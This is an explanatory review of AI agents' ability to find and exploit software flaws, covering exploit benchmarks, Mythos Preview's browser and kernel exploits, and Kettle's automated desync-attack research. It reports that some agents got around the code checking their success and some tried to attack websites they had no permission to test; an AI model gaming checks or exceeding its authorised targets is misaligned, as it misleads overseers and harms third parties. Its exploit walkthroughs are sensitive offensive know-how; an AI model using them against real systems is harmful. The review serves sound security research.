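*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 541 past attacks, and the best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. An earlier benchmark, EVMBench, used 120 flaws from professional code-review contests. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), its creators concluded that agents had more difficulty finding the flaws than repairing or exploiting them. The results for repair differ, perhaps because the benchmarks use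 different tasks and tests, but agents missed many of the flaws in both.

*LogicScan* (2026) reports that a model finds business-logic flaws much better with a specialised scaffold than alone. On one set of contracts, LogicScan found 82.8% of the flawed functions and 66.5% of its reports were correct, compared with 44.8% and 18.4% for the model alone. Because LogicScan checks contracts against rules derived from a consensus about how such contracts should behave, it can wrongly flag unusual but legitimate designs, as it did in one case.

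### Cryptography and closed-source programs

Cryptographic software usually has written rules. For example, a published standard defines exactly when software must reject a certificate, the digital document that proves a website's identity. A library that wrongly accepts a forged certificate still works normally for honest visitors, so a search for crashes may never find the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries. The weaknesses were in code for TLS (which secures web connections), AES-GCM (which encrypts data) and SSH (used to log in to remote computers). The mistakes were in the software, not the underlying mathematics, and some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private messages. One critical flaw, which let an attacker bypass a certificate check, became public on the day of Anthropic's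 post.

The model also found web applications that let a stranger become an administrator, or log in without a password or second security code. It found that the Linux kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs an address from the kernel's own memory, which undermines a defence that relies on keeping such addresses secret. A sanitizer would not have reported this, because no program had read memory it should not have.

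For closed-source software, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. Agents then searched the reconstruction for flaws and checked the ones they suspected against the original program. They found flaws that let an attacker crash servers remotely, take full control of smartphones and bypass a phone's lock screen, but Anthropic does not say which were logic flaws.

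These results are evidence that agents can find such flaws, but they don't show how often. Carlini and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or the rate of false alarms for logic flaws. Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so the team published digital fingerprints of some reports instead of the reports themselves. A fingerprint can later prove that Anthropic had a particular document in April 2026, but not that the document was correct. Access control and smart contracts now have benchmarks with known answers, while the evidence for cryptography and closed-source programs still consists of individual successes.

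### An advantage over older tools

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) argues that language models are good at finding logic flaws. Fuzzers look for crashes and static analysers look for data reaching dangerous operations, whereas a model can work out what the developer was trying to do and notice a special case that defeats it. Google's example is a criminal group's zero-day, a logic flaw that made it possible to bypass two-factor authentication. The report also says that models struggle with the complicated permission systems of large organisations.

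Agents can be much better than older tools at finding logic flaws and still be less dependable there than with memory errors. They found access-control flaws that static analysers missed entirely, but also missed many such flaws and raised many false alarms. Older tools remain competitive where an expert can write the rule in advance. On a standard set of injection flaws in Java, CodeQL separated vulnerable code from safe code better than ABSENTIA did, though ABSENTIA was ahead in Python.

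GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a scaffold based on what the developer intended the program to do. Before looking for flaws, a model writes down what each part of the program is for, who uses it and what they can normally do. Later steps check every suspected flaw against those notes. By the time of the post, GitHub's researchers had used the scaffold to report more than 80 vulnerabilities, about 20 of which were public. They say the model rejected many unrealistic suggestions and rarely invented problems.

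One of the flaws, now fixed, was in the chat program Rocket.Chat. Part of the program started checking a user's password but treated the check as successful without waiting for the result, so any password worked. A model needs no special knowledge of Rocket.Chat to recognize this flaw, because the purpose of a password check is well known.

Outline, a program for sharing documents, had a subtler flaw. Users needed permission to manage a document's members before they could share it with another person, but they needed only permission to edit it to share it with a group. An editor could therefore add a group they belonged to and gain an administrator's powers over the document. The code for adding one person already had the right rule, so an agent could find the mistake by comparing that code with the code for adding a group. When a program doesn't enforce a rule anywhere, the agent has no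 correct version to compare with and has to know what people expect, as with Android's Markup tool, which kept the cropped part of a picture.

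## Can agents turn a new flaw into a working exploit?

Agents have confirmed many of their discoveries by making a program crash. An attacker usually wants more, such as running code on the target, and many flaws don't allow that. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that isolates customers' virtual machines from one another, and could use it to write outside the permitted memory, but failed to build an exploit.

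### From a small error to control

An attacker usually exploits a memory flaw by gaining a series of limited abilities, called primitives, each of which helps to gain the next. One primitive might let the attacker read a chosen place in memory, and another might let them write to one. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, describe how GPT-5.4 did this in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The agent started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed a developer version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the normal version.

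1. The agent worked out that V8 was making a wrong assumption about an object's type. It rewrote the lines so that the normal version mistook an ordinary object for a piece of text.
2. V8 then read memory beyond the end of the object.
3. From what it could now read, the agent learned where V8 kept its data. It built a fake text object that let it read any address.
4. It located useful code that was already in memory and used another fake object to make V8 run it.

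The original crash showed only that the type was wrong. The later steps required knowing how V8 arranges its memory at runtime, which isn't needed to find the flaw.

Wang and colleagues had switched off several defences for this test, and GPT-5.4 failed when they switched those defences back on. One was address randomisation, which puts code and data in a different place each time a program starts. Another was a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over gains little access to anything else.

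A major reason exploits often need several flaws is that operating systems load code at random places in memory. Suppose the kernel can start at any of 512 places. An attacker who can write to memory but not read it has a 1 in 512 chance of guessing the right one, and a wrong guess may crash the machine. A second flaw that reveals one kernel address removes the need to guess. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it had not managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans.

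Long chains may also explain why success at exploitation can rise suddenly. If an exploit takes *n* steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance of completing it is

pⁿ

If an exploit takes eight steps, an agent that gets each one right 60% of the time completes it in 1.7% of attempts. At 95% per step, the agent completes it in 66% of attempts. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry them, but a moderate improvement at each step can still greatly increase how often the agent succeeds.

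### Six requests to a FreeBSD server

The best-documented case of an agent writing an exploit for a zero-day it found itself involves the FreeBSD file server. Mythos Preview found an overflow there after several hours of scanning hundreds of kernel files, then wrote a complete exploit, with no human help after the initial request. Small models could recognise the same overflow when shown the faulty function.

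The overflow could write up to 304 bytes into neighbouring memory. That memory included a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who overwrites it can choose what runs next. Mythos Preview used a standard method called return-oriented programming, which strings together short pieces of code already in the kernel.

Two common defences were missing. One was a stack canary, a secret value that a program places in front of the return address. The program checks the value before using the address and stops if an overflow has changed it. FreeBSD's settings added canaries only to functions that used arrays of characters, and this function used an array of integers. FreeBSD also did not randomise the kernel's address. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone they might have assumed a canary made the flaw harmless, but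 writing the exploit showed how serious it was.

The remaining difficulty was that only 200 of the overflowing bytes were usable, and the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview split the attack across six requests. The first five stored pieces of data in unused kernel memory, and the sixth used them to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow administrator login.

Carlini and colleagues call this a rather standard exploit. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the main advance was that Mythos Preview did so without any.

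### What the 181 Firefox exploits were

The most widely quoted evidence of Mythos Preview's skill is that it turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the test. The model received crashes in 50 categories, all found by Opus 4.6, and had five attempts starting from each category, or 250 in total. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to a place that JavaScript cannot normally reach. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, which often used the same flaws. That is a success rate of 72.4%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

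flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* makes three main objections to this result. Nearly all the successes relied on two flaws, the test left out important browser defences, and a different model had found the flaws. The system card confirms all three, but they weaken different claims.

Anthropic repeated the test without the two flaws. Full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to the system card's charts, which would be 11 attempts if there were again 250. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results, shows that Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, slightly more than the 84.0% in the original test. It could usually turn a crash into partial control but rarely finish the exploit. flyingpenguin therefore goes too far in concluding that Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from the older Sonnet 4.6 without the two flaws.

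Choosing a promising flaw was also part of the task. The model could survey all the crashes in each attempt, and a real attacker would also choose the easiest flaw. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have picked the same two flaws and then failed to exploit them. It did better once those flaws were removed, because it explored the others more thoroughly. Anthropic answers the concern about range by noting that Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and unreliably. Those counts are a better measure of how many flaws each model could exploit than the comparison of 181 with 2, which mainly shows how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit the easiest ones.

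The missing defences limit what the test shows about real browsers. Anthropic ran the JavaScript engine in an imitation of the Firefox process that displays web pages, but without the sandbox that normally confines that process. An attacker with one of these exploits would still have to escape the sandbox to control the computer. Carlini and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, although their main text says every exploit in the post worked against a fully defended system.

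They also describe a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They gave no details because the flaws were still unpatched. In a separate test by outside evaluators, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with current patches.

The third objection rules out the Firefox test as evidence that agents can find new flaws, but starting all the models from the same crashes helps in measuring how well they exploit flaws.

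### Seven thousand places to start

In another Anthropic test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, or places where data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It rated the worst result on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a full control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides which code the program runs next.

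Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks, all in fully patched software. That is about one hijack per 700 runs, which is a low rate, but the model had to both find a flaw and exploit it in each run.

Minor crashes rose to a little over twice the older models' totals, while full hijacks rose from none to ten. This suggests that exploitation had improved more than discovery. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 after combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because spending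 on such searches had also risen sharply.

Similarly, Anthropic found that a later model, Opus 5, had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

### How much the defences still stop

ExploitGym tests exploitation on a larger scale, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Researchers at several universities designed it, with feedback from AI companies. An agent receives the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code that the system should forbid and to retrieve a secret. Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the main defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

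| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits in the same tasks with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's, and every exploit by the four weakest models. They are still useful, but by spring 2026 the two best agents could sometimes get past them without human help.

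Even with the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 157 tasks, or 17%. But many of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of them can, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 27% of the tasks where code execution is possible. Each agent also had only one attempt per task. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours.

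The agents did not always use the flaw they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved another 69 secrets by exploiting other flaws, and GPT-5.5 another 90. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw in nearby code. Less often, it decided that the original flaw would not lead to a working exploit and searched the program for others, sometimes with a fuzzer. Some of these may have been known flaws in old software rather than new discoveries, but they show that an agent trying to write an exploit may also find other flaws.

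ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, measures partial progress on 41 patched V8 flaws by checking for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control. Unlike the GPT-5.4 example, it keeps V8's own sandbox on, and it rearranges memory between tests so that an exploit cannot rely on a fixed address.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models gained useful powers inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution within V8 on 21 of the 41 flaws, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did so on two. In a browser, such access gives control of one tab, not the whole computer.

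### Starting from the patch

A patch also helps an agent, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows which code was wrong. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested this in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), using recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel. They checked separately whether a model could trigger each flaw and whether it could exploit it.

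| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly close at triggering the flaws but far apart at exploiting them. On Windows, Opus 4.8 could sometimes read memory, write to memory and learn a kernel address. These are most of the capabilities needed for an attack, but it could not combine them into one that worked.

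Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. An attacker would also have to find unpatched computers, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection, which these figures do not include.

The Firefox half used only the JavaScript engine, as in the earlier test. The Windows half was more realistic. The agents had no source code and had to turn an ordinary account on a running copy of Windows Server 2025 into one with full control, despite the kernel's defences. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited at least one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

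### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose again in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these results for the new model and its predecessor, both without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, scored 30.4% on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks, if the estimate of their number is right. The percentages are hard to compare with the original results because OpenAI removed the time limit. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5, nearly twice its score in the original two-hour test.

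OpenAI built the third test because it worried that models had seen the older flaws in training. The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much that earlier exposure had helped, because the third test also uses official releases of Chrome and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because of a limit on the number of steps, and its score rose to 11.5% when that limit mattered less.

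GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days during the new test and, according to OpenAI, used them in an exploit chain. This is strong evidence that the model was not just repeating published exploits.

Findings differ more on the best-defended systems. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra used unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and gain greater privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. These findings can both be true, because the two groups may have used different targets and defined "hardened" differently. The evidence so far that the model can defeat such systems comes from OpenAI.

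### New methods or known ones?

Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" that chains together well-understood primitives. Mythos Preview found new flaws and combined primitives in some new ways, but it used known exploitation techniques. They add that most human exploit writers do not invent techniques either. The ExploitGym results fit this description. When agents got past randomisation or the V8 sandbox, Wang and colleagues could usually identify the technique as a known one.

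Recombining known methods can still take considerable ingenuity. In one test, Mythos Preview started from a patched Linux flaw that revealed one byte of memory at a time. A Linux defence blocked the model from reading most of the data it needed, so it worked out which kinds of memory the defence did not cover. One of these held the kernel's temporary notes about the exploit's own request, and the model found a missing address there. It then used a second known flaw to take control. The whole exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

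That flaw had been public for more than a year, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of old Linux flaws. They doubt that memorization explains the result, because the model wrote similarly complex exploits for unpublished flaws.

A case from ExploitBench comes closer to a new method. The public exploits for one V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about it, so the model probably did not copy it.

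Even so, two people had already thought of the plan, and Mythos Preview used it on only one flaw, so it doesn't amount to a new attack technique. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can "develop new ways to exploit" unknown flaws, but that description fits any exploit for a previously unknown flaw, even one made entirely of familiar steps.

The published exploits are therefore best described as skillful combinations of known techniques, produced at a speed few human specialists could match. They are weak evidence about whether agents can invent new techniques, because a familiar method was usually the quickest way to succeed in these tests, as it was in the searches for flaws.

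## Can agents invent a new attack technique?

James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, tested whether an AI system could invent new methods of attack. Kettle runs the company's yearly list of the best new web hacking techniques. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, which invents possible attack techniques and tests them on live websites. Kettle presented it in August 2026, three months after Stenberg wrote that AI tools find only established kinds of error.

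### Two servers on one connection

The HTTP Terminator looks for desynchronisation, or "desync", attacks. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a request, a short piece of text that names the page. A request can also carry data, such as a completed form. The lines at the top of the request, called headers, give details such as the length of that data.

On many websites, a front-end server receives visitors' requests and forwards them to a back-end server, which prepares the pages. *The Desync Endgame Begins* explains that the front-end typically sends different visitors' requests over a shared pool of connections. In HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol that is still common between these servers, the boundaries between requests are weak, so each server has to work out for itself where one request ends and the next begins.

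Suppose an attacker sends a request that the front-end measures as 300 bytes long and the back-end as 260. The front-end forwards all 300 bytes, but the back-end answers the first 260 and treats the other 40 as the start of the next request. When another visitor's request arrives on the same connection, the back-end appends it to those 40 bytes, so the attacker has altered that visitor's request.

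If the leftover bytes form a complete request, the back-end sends two responses where the front-end expects one. The next visitor gets the extra response, and each later visitor gets the response meant for the visitor before them. An attacker who sends another request at the right moment may receive somebody else's page, including the credentials that keep that person logged in. Kettle focused on this attack, called response queue poisoning, because researchers had studied it less than other uses of desync.

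### What would count as new

Kettle decided in advance that a discovery could be new in any of four ways:

- a trigger, which is a particular feature of a request that makes the two servers measure it differently
- a pattern, which is a general way of producing the difference, such as hiding a header from one server but not the other
- a desync class, which describes how the two measurements differ, for example when the front-end ignores a length that the back-end obeys
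- a way of turning a desync into real harm, or of making an existing way work better

A desync class is much narrower than a vulnerability class, because MITRE's catalogue puts this whole family of attacks in one entry.

Kettle added that a trigger is probably a real research discovery if it works on several makes of server, but may just be a bug if it works on only one product. Kettle also considers an idea only a lead until it works on a live website that somebody else runs. A model that reads one server's code can easily produce original-looking attacks that fail in every realistic combination of front-end and back-end.

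Kettle chose desync attacks to be able to judge the system's findings reliably. After reviving interest in these attacks in 2019, Kettle spent four years studying them and gave four major conference talks about them. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), a summary of the project, explains that Kettle would know if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery.

The system copies Kettle's own four-stage method. It generates possible techniques (ideation), tests which ones work (evaluation), turns those into attacks with a real effect (weaponisation), and uses each discovery to look for others (the cascade).

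### Could a model reinvent a secret technique?

Kettle first wanted to know how to get original ideas from a model. Kettle had already invented a technique, checked that it worked and never published it. This technique made an unusually good test because a model could not have learned it from Kettle's papers.

The technique, called the protocol ruler, shows whether a front-end server alters requests before forwarding them. Most servers reject a header above a certain length. A front-end that changes a header's text usually changes its length too, so the sender reaches the back-end's limit sooner or later than expected. In Kettle's example, the limit was 64,040 characters. It fell to 64,030 when Kettle replaced two ordinary characters with an unusual two-byte sequence, which showed that the front-end had made the sequence ten bytes longer.

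Kettle asked models how to detect such changes and counted how often they proposed the ruler.

| Question | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect that a front-end alters its input | Best available at the start | 0% |
| The same for one kind of text, with an easy but often unavailable method ruled out | Best available at the start | 5% |
| With a related technique added as inspiration | Best available at the start | 0% |
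| With the related technique as inspiration | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The related technique, which had led Kettle to the ruler, detects whether a server tries to connect to a given address. It compares how long the server takes to respond to a name of the maximum permitted length with how long it takes to respond to a name one character longer. The length limit was the useful idea for the new problem, but the earlier models focused on the timing. Kettle concluded that every extra sentence in a prompt risks pulling a model towards the wrong idea.

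As in the OpenBSD search, a model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if the system runs it many times. A model with a 5% success rate needs 59 independent tries for a 95% chance of proposing the technique at least once, and a model with a 30% rate needs nine. The evaluation stage then has to pick out the good answer.

The test is weak evidence for other reasons too. It covers one technique, and Kettle does not say how many tries the percentages represent. Kettle also gives no separate figure for GPT-5.6 Sol without the hint, so the 30% does not show how much the hint helped. Finally, Kettle knew the answer when choosing the hint, whereas a researcher with an unsolved problem would not know which of a hundred older techniques to suggest to the model.

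### Thirty thousand ideas from 138 documents

Kettle next asked a model for new ways to confuse web servers, leaving out the usual names for desync attacks so that it would not repeat the literature. The model mostly repeated it anyway, and many of its suggestions looked like copies of Kettle's own published work. The best of the rest were not original either, but they were obscure enough to seem new to someone who did not know the field. Even if Kettle had asked the same question 10,000 times, the model would not have produced a new idea each time.

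To solve this, Kettle gave the model a different starting point each time. Researchers in this field often get ideas by reading RFCs, the public documents that specify how internet protocols work. Kettle collected 138 of them, covering the web and email, and split them into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, he had a model propose one to five requests inspired by it. This produced about 30,000 distinct candidates, or about two per fragment.

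One fragment, for example, required a program that sends data in its first messages on a secure connection to supply two specific pieces of information. The model proposed a web request with a header related to one but nothing for the other. This caused a desync on only one live website, which had an unusual combination of servers.

This stage resembles checklist testing in that the system works through a long list and tries something for each entry. But the entries are rules for how software should behave, not descriptions of weaknesses, so the model had to imagine how a server might get each rule wrong. Kettle had planned to add mailing lists and bug reports as sources of ideas, but found so much with the RFCs that it wasn't necessary. The method depends on having such a list, and other fields may have no comparable set of documents.

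### A test that could recognise the unexpected

The system tested the candidates on about 30,000 websites whose owners had given permission through a bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay people who report flaws) or a similar disclosure policy. It sent each site less than one request a second. Kettle says that the system would eventually try more than a billion combinations on every site, which would take more than 30 years at that rate.

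To test a candidate, the system first sends an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends the candidate over a separate connection and repeats the ordinary request. If the response changes, the candidate may have interfered with a request it should not affect.

This test doesn't specify what the changed response should look like, so it can detect a kind of desync that nobody has described, much as AddressSanitizer can detect a bad memory write whatever its cause. A second round of tests uses known forms of attack to check whether the new trigger leads to a familiar kind of desync.

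Kettle considers automatic testing the most important part of the system. With 30,000 candidates to test, a test that raises false alarms would make the real discoveries hard to find, and one that is too specific would find only what its designer had expected. Kettle advises researchers who prefer to work by hand to choose subjects that are extremely hard to test automatically, because AI systems are less likely to get there first.

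The tests confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems, about 2% of the sites. More than 200 of them, including an American bank's, were vulnerable to the same trigger. The trigger came from a line about a label that servers attach to a response containing several separate pieces of a file. Kettle would have paid little attention to that line, because it concerned responses and desync attacks use requests. The model put the label on a request. Its original design was elaborate and did not work on any site, but a simpler request with the same label worked on several makes of server.

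### From a trigger to a real attack

A confirmed trigger shows that one request can affect another, but it doesn't show that an attacker could do anything useful with it. Early in the project, Kettle passed a trigger to a collaborator, Paolo Arnolfo, who used it to reach an airport's staff pages, with details of flights, passengers and luggage. Kettle then gave agents the job of finding ways to exploit triggers.

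The agents were bad at it, and even the strongest models made mistakes that Kettle associates with novice testers. For example, a server that receives two ordinary requests on one connection will normally send two responses, and the agents mistook this for proof of a vulnerability. Better instructions did not help. Kettle eventually solved one version of the problem by giving the agents a connection-reuse control that did nothing.

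Kettle also stopped letting the agents judge their own success. An agent could write most of the attack, but code that it could not edit decided whether the attack had worked. At first the agents got around this check too, for instance by describing the victim's response in terms that also matched the response the attacker received. After Kettle closed these gaps, the system produced no false positives. Some agents also tried to attack websites they had no permission to test.

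The agents contributed a new method at this stage. Response queue poisoning often fails because the back-end's two responses arrive close together. The front-end may read past the end of the first response and close the connection because of the extra data. The only known remedy had been to send a huge number of requests very quickly, which often failed too and could take the website offline.

Kettle asked an agent for ways to make the attack more reliable, and it proposed 16. Agents and ordinary code then tested each one on every target, and one survived. It leaves the attacker's hidden request one byte short. The back-end waits for the missing byte before sending a second response, so the front-end has no surplus data to detect. The first byte of the next visitor's request completes the hidden request, and the back-end then sends the extra response.

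This "dangling-byte" technique removed the timing problem. It was very effective on every target whose back-end accepted a visitor's request with the first byte missing. Kettle had not expected all 15 other ideas to fail, and was about to investigate why when another line of research took priority. Some may have failed because of faults in the testing code, which had hidden at least one good idea.

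### What the accidents led to

Many of the later discoveries began with something going wrong. In one case, a fault in the testing code garbled a candidate, and the garbled version made an investment website reveal part of its memory. Kettle realised that the system had probably been causing other dangerous behaviour but ignoring everything except desyncs, and added a check for responses that mixed text with unreadable data.

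The new check flagged a site that sent two different responses to one request. Kettle calls this response forking and regards it as effectively a new desync class, because it doesn't depend on two servers measuring a request's length differently. It did not produce a working attack on that site, so it is still a lead to investigate.

While looking for a better example, Kettle extended the check again. This time it exposed a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used front-end. The developers have since patched the vulnerability (CVE-2026-63078). The model had deviated from its instructions and written a request suited to a different kind of attack, and a random change by the testing code made it useful. Kettle had examined each finding in this chain and supervised the code change that led to the next.

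Another chain began after the system found a flaw in products from BeyondTrust, a security company, which wanted a simpler way to reproduce it. While designing one, Kettle thought of a new test, which drew attention to a Meta server. If a request included its length twice, the server treated the length as zero, even when both values were correct and identical. Arnolfo and another collaborator, Francesco Mariani, then used the idea to exploit a login server.

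Kettle wondered why the HTTP Terminator had not found that login server first. The model had invented many triggers of this type months earlier, but the testing code had been corrupting them before sending them. After Kettle fixed the fault, the system found that one of the triggers worked on most of a bank's public infrastructure. While proving the attack, it accidentally stole a long-lived key to one of the bank's services. The bank later traced the problem to a misconfigured Citrix product.

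### Shared-Parser Confusion

Kettle also tried to automate the cascade. A model received the evidence for each finding and the fragment that had inspired it. It had to suggest explanations for the server's behaviour, consider whether they had wider consequences, and take the idea to its logical extreme. It could make small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. A follow-up message telling it to think bigger helped a little.

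The most important result came from the label that had exposed more than 200 sites. The model wrote that the rule behind the label was for responses, but that a server might use the same parser (the code that reads a message) for requests too. Such a server would apply the rule to requests by mistake. In some runs, the model generalised further, writing that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

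Kettle named this idea Shared-Parser Confusion. A tester trying to confuse a server with a request would normally try only the features that belong in requests. If the server's parser also handles responses, every feature intended for responses is worth trying too. The idea also explained why some servers act on a request that contains the header for setting a cookie, which had puzzled Kettle because only servers are supposed to send that header.

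Kettle then searched for earlier work. The closest was by the researcher Orange Tsai, whose 2024 attacks on the Apache web server included one based on the response header that redirects a browser. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai concentrated on Apache and did not turn the observation into a method for attacking unrelated servers. So the general idea seems to be new, but a person had already found a similar attack.

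PortSwigger's summary calls Shared-Parser Confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", while Kettle's paper usually calls it an attack concept. On the four-part scale of novelty, it is a new attack technique because it is a reusable method that works against many products. An argument that it is a new class of vulnerability would depend on the programmer's mistake, which is to apply a rule meant for one kind of message to another. That mistake could be a new narrow category, but it probably falls under an existing broad category for software that misinterprets its input.

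It is also too early to say how widely the technique applies. The 200 sites are good evidence that one response feature can be dangerous in a request, and the cookie header suggests that a second can be too. Kettle expects many more attacks over the coming years, a prediction other researchers can now test.

The model's other two suggestions are less developed. Status-line injection concerns servers that copy part of a request into the first line of their response without checking it. Range cache poisoning might cause a server to store a fragment of a page as the whole page. Both describe real behaviour on live servers, but nobody has yet shown that an attacker could use either to do harm.

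### Who discovered what?

The findings differ in how much of the work was the system's own.

| Finding | The system's part | Kettle's part | Proved on live sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many new triggers | Invented and confirmed them | Designed the method and the tests | Yes |
| Stating the same length twice | Invented it and later used it in an attack | Recognised the effect and repaired the tests that had hidden it | Yes |
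| Dangling-byte technique | Proposed and confirmed it | Set the problem | Yes |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Proposed the general idea in some runs | Recognised its importance and validated it | Yes, for a label meant for responses |
| Response forking | Triggered the behaviour | Investigated it and saw what it was | Behaviour seen, but no working attack |
| Status-line injection and range cache poisoning | Proposed them | Judged them worth further research | Behaviour seen, but no working attack |

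The dangling-byte technique is the clearest example of the system inventing something on its own. Kettle asked for ideas about a known problem, and the agents came up with the technique and showed that it worked. Kettle also credits the system with the pattern of repeated lengths, though that pattern was discovered only after a person had found the effect another way.

Shared-Parser Confusion is more significant, but its discovery was less autonomous. The model stated the idea only some of the time, among a stream of other suggestions that Kettle had to review by hand. Without an expert, a system might have produced the same sentence and done nothing with it. Kettle writes, "Neither of us would have discovered it alone."

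Kettle concludes that AI can certainly do novel security research without help, but does much more when a researcher joins in at the cascade. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, likewise reports that the strongest findings came when Kettle stepped back in to decide which odd results deserved attention. This division of labour may reflect the models of mid-2026 and the system's design as much as any lasting limit. Kettle regrets hard-coding the checks for unusual behaviour, which prevented the system from adding new ones.

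Even the autonomous parts relied on expert knowledge that Kettle had built in, including the research method and the definition of success. Kettle was also the main judge of what was new, and he works for PortSwigger, which sells an AI testing product influenced by the project. But few people are better qualified to judge, and PortSwigger has published the system's source code, so others can run it.

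### Attacks on RSA

Success in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, can also require a new idea. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that the field suits agents particularly well because its goals are exact and a computer can check an answer immediately. The paper also says that agents have begun to formulate new attack techniques, though a language model without a specialised scaffold gets stuck on difficult problems.

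RSA is a widely used method for encrypting messages and signing documents. Its public key contains an exponent *e* and a large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from *N* is extremely slow if they are large enough. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains, anyone who does recover them can calculate

φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1)

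and then find the private exponent *d*, for which *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by φ(N). With *p* = 5, *q* = 11 and *e* = 3, for example, *N* is 55 and φ(N) is 40, so *d* is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81. With *d*, an attacker can read messages or forge signatures even if the software contains no mistakes.

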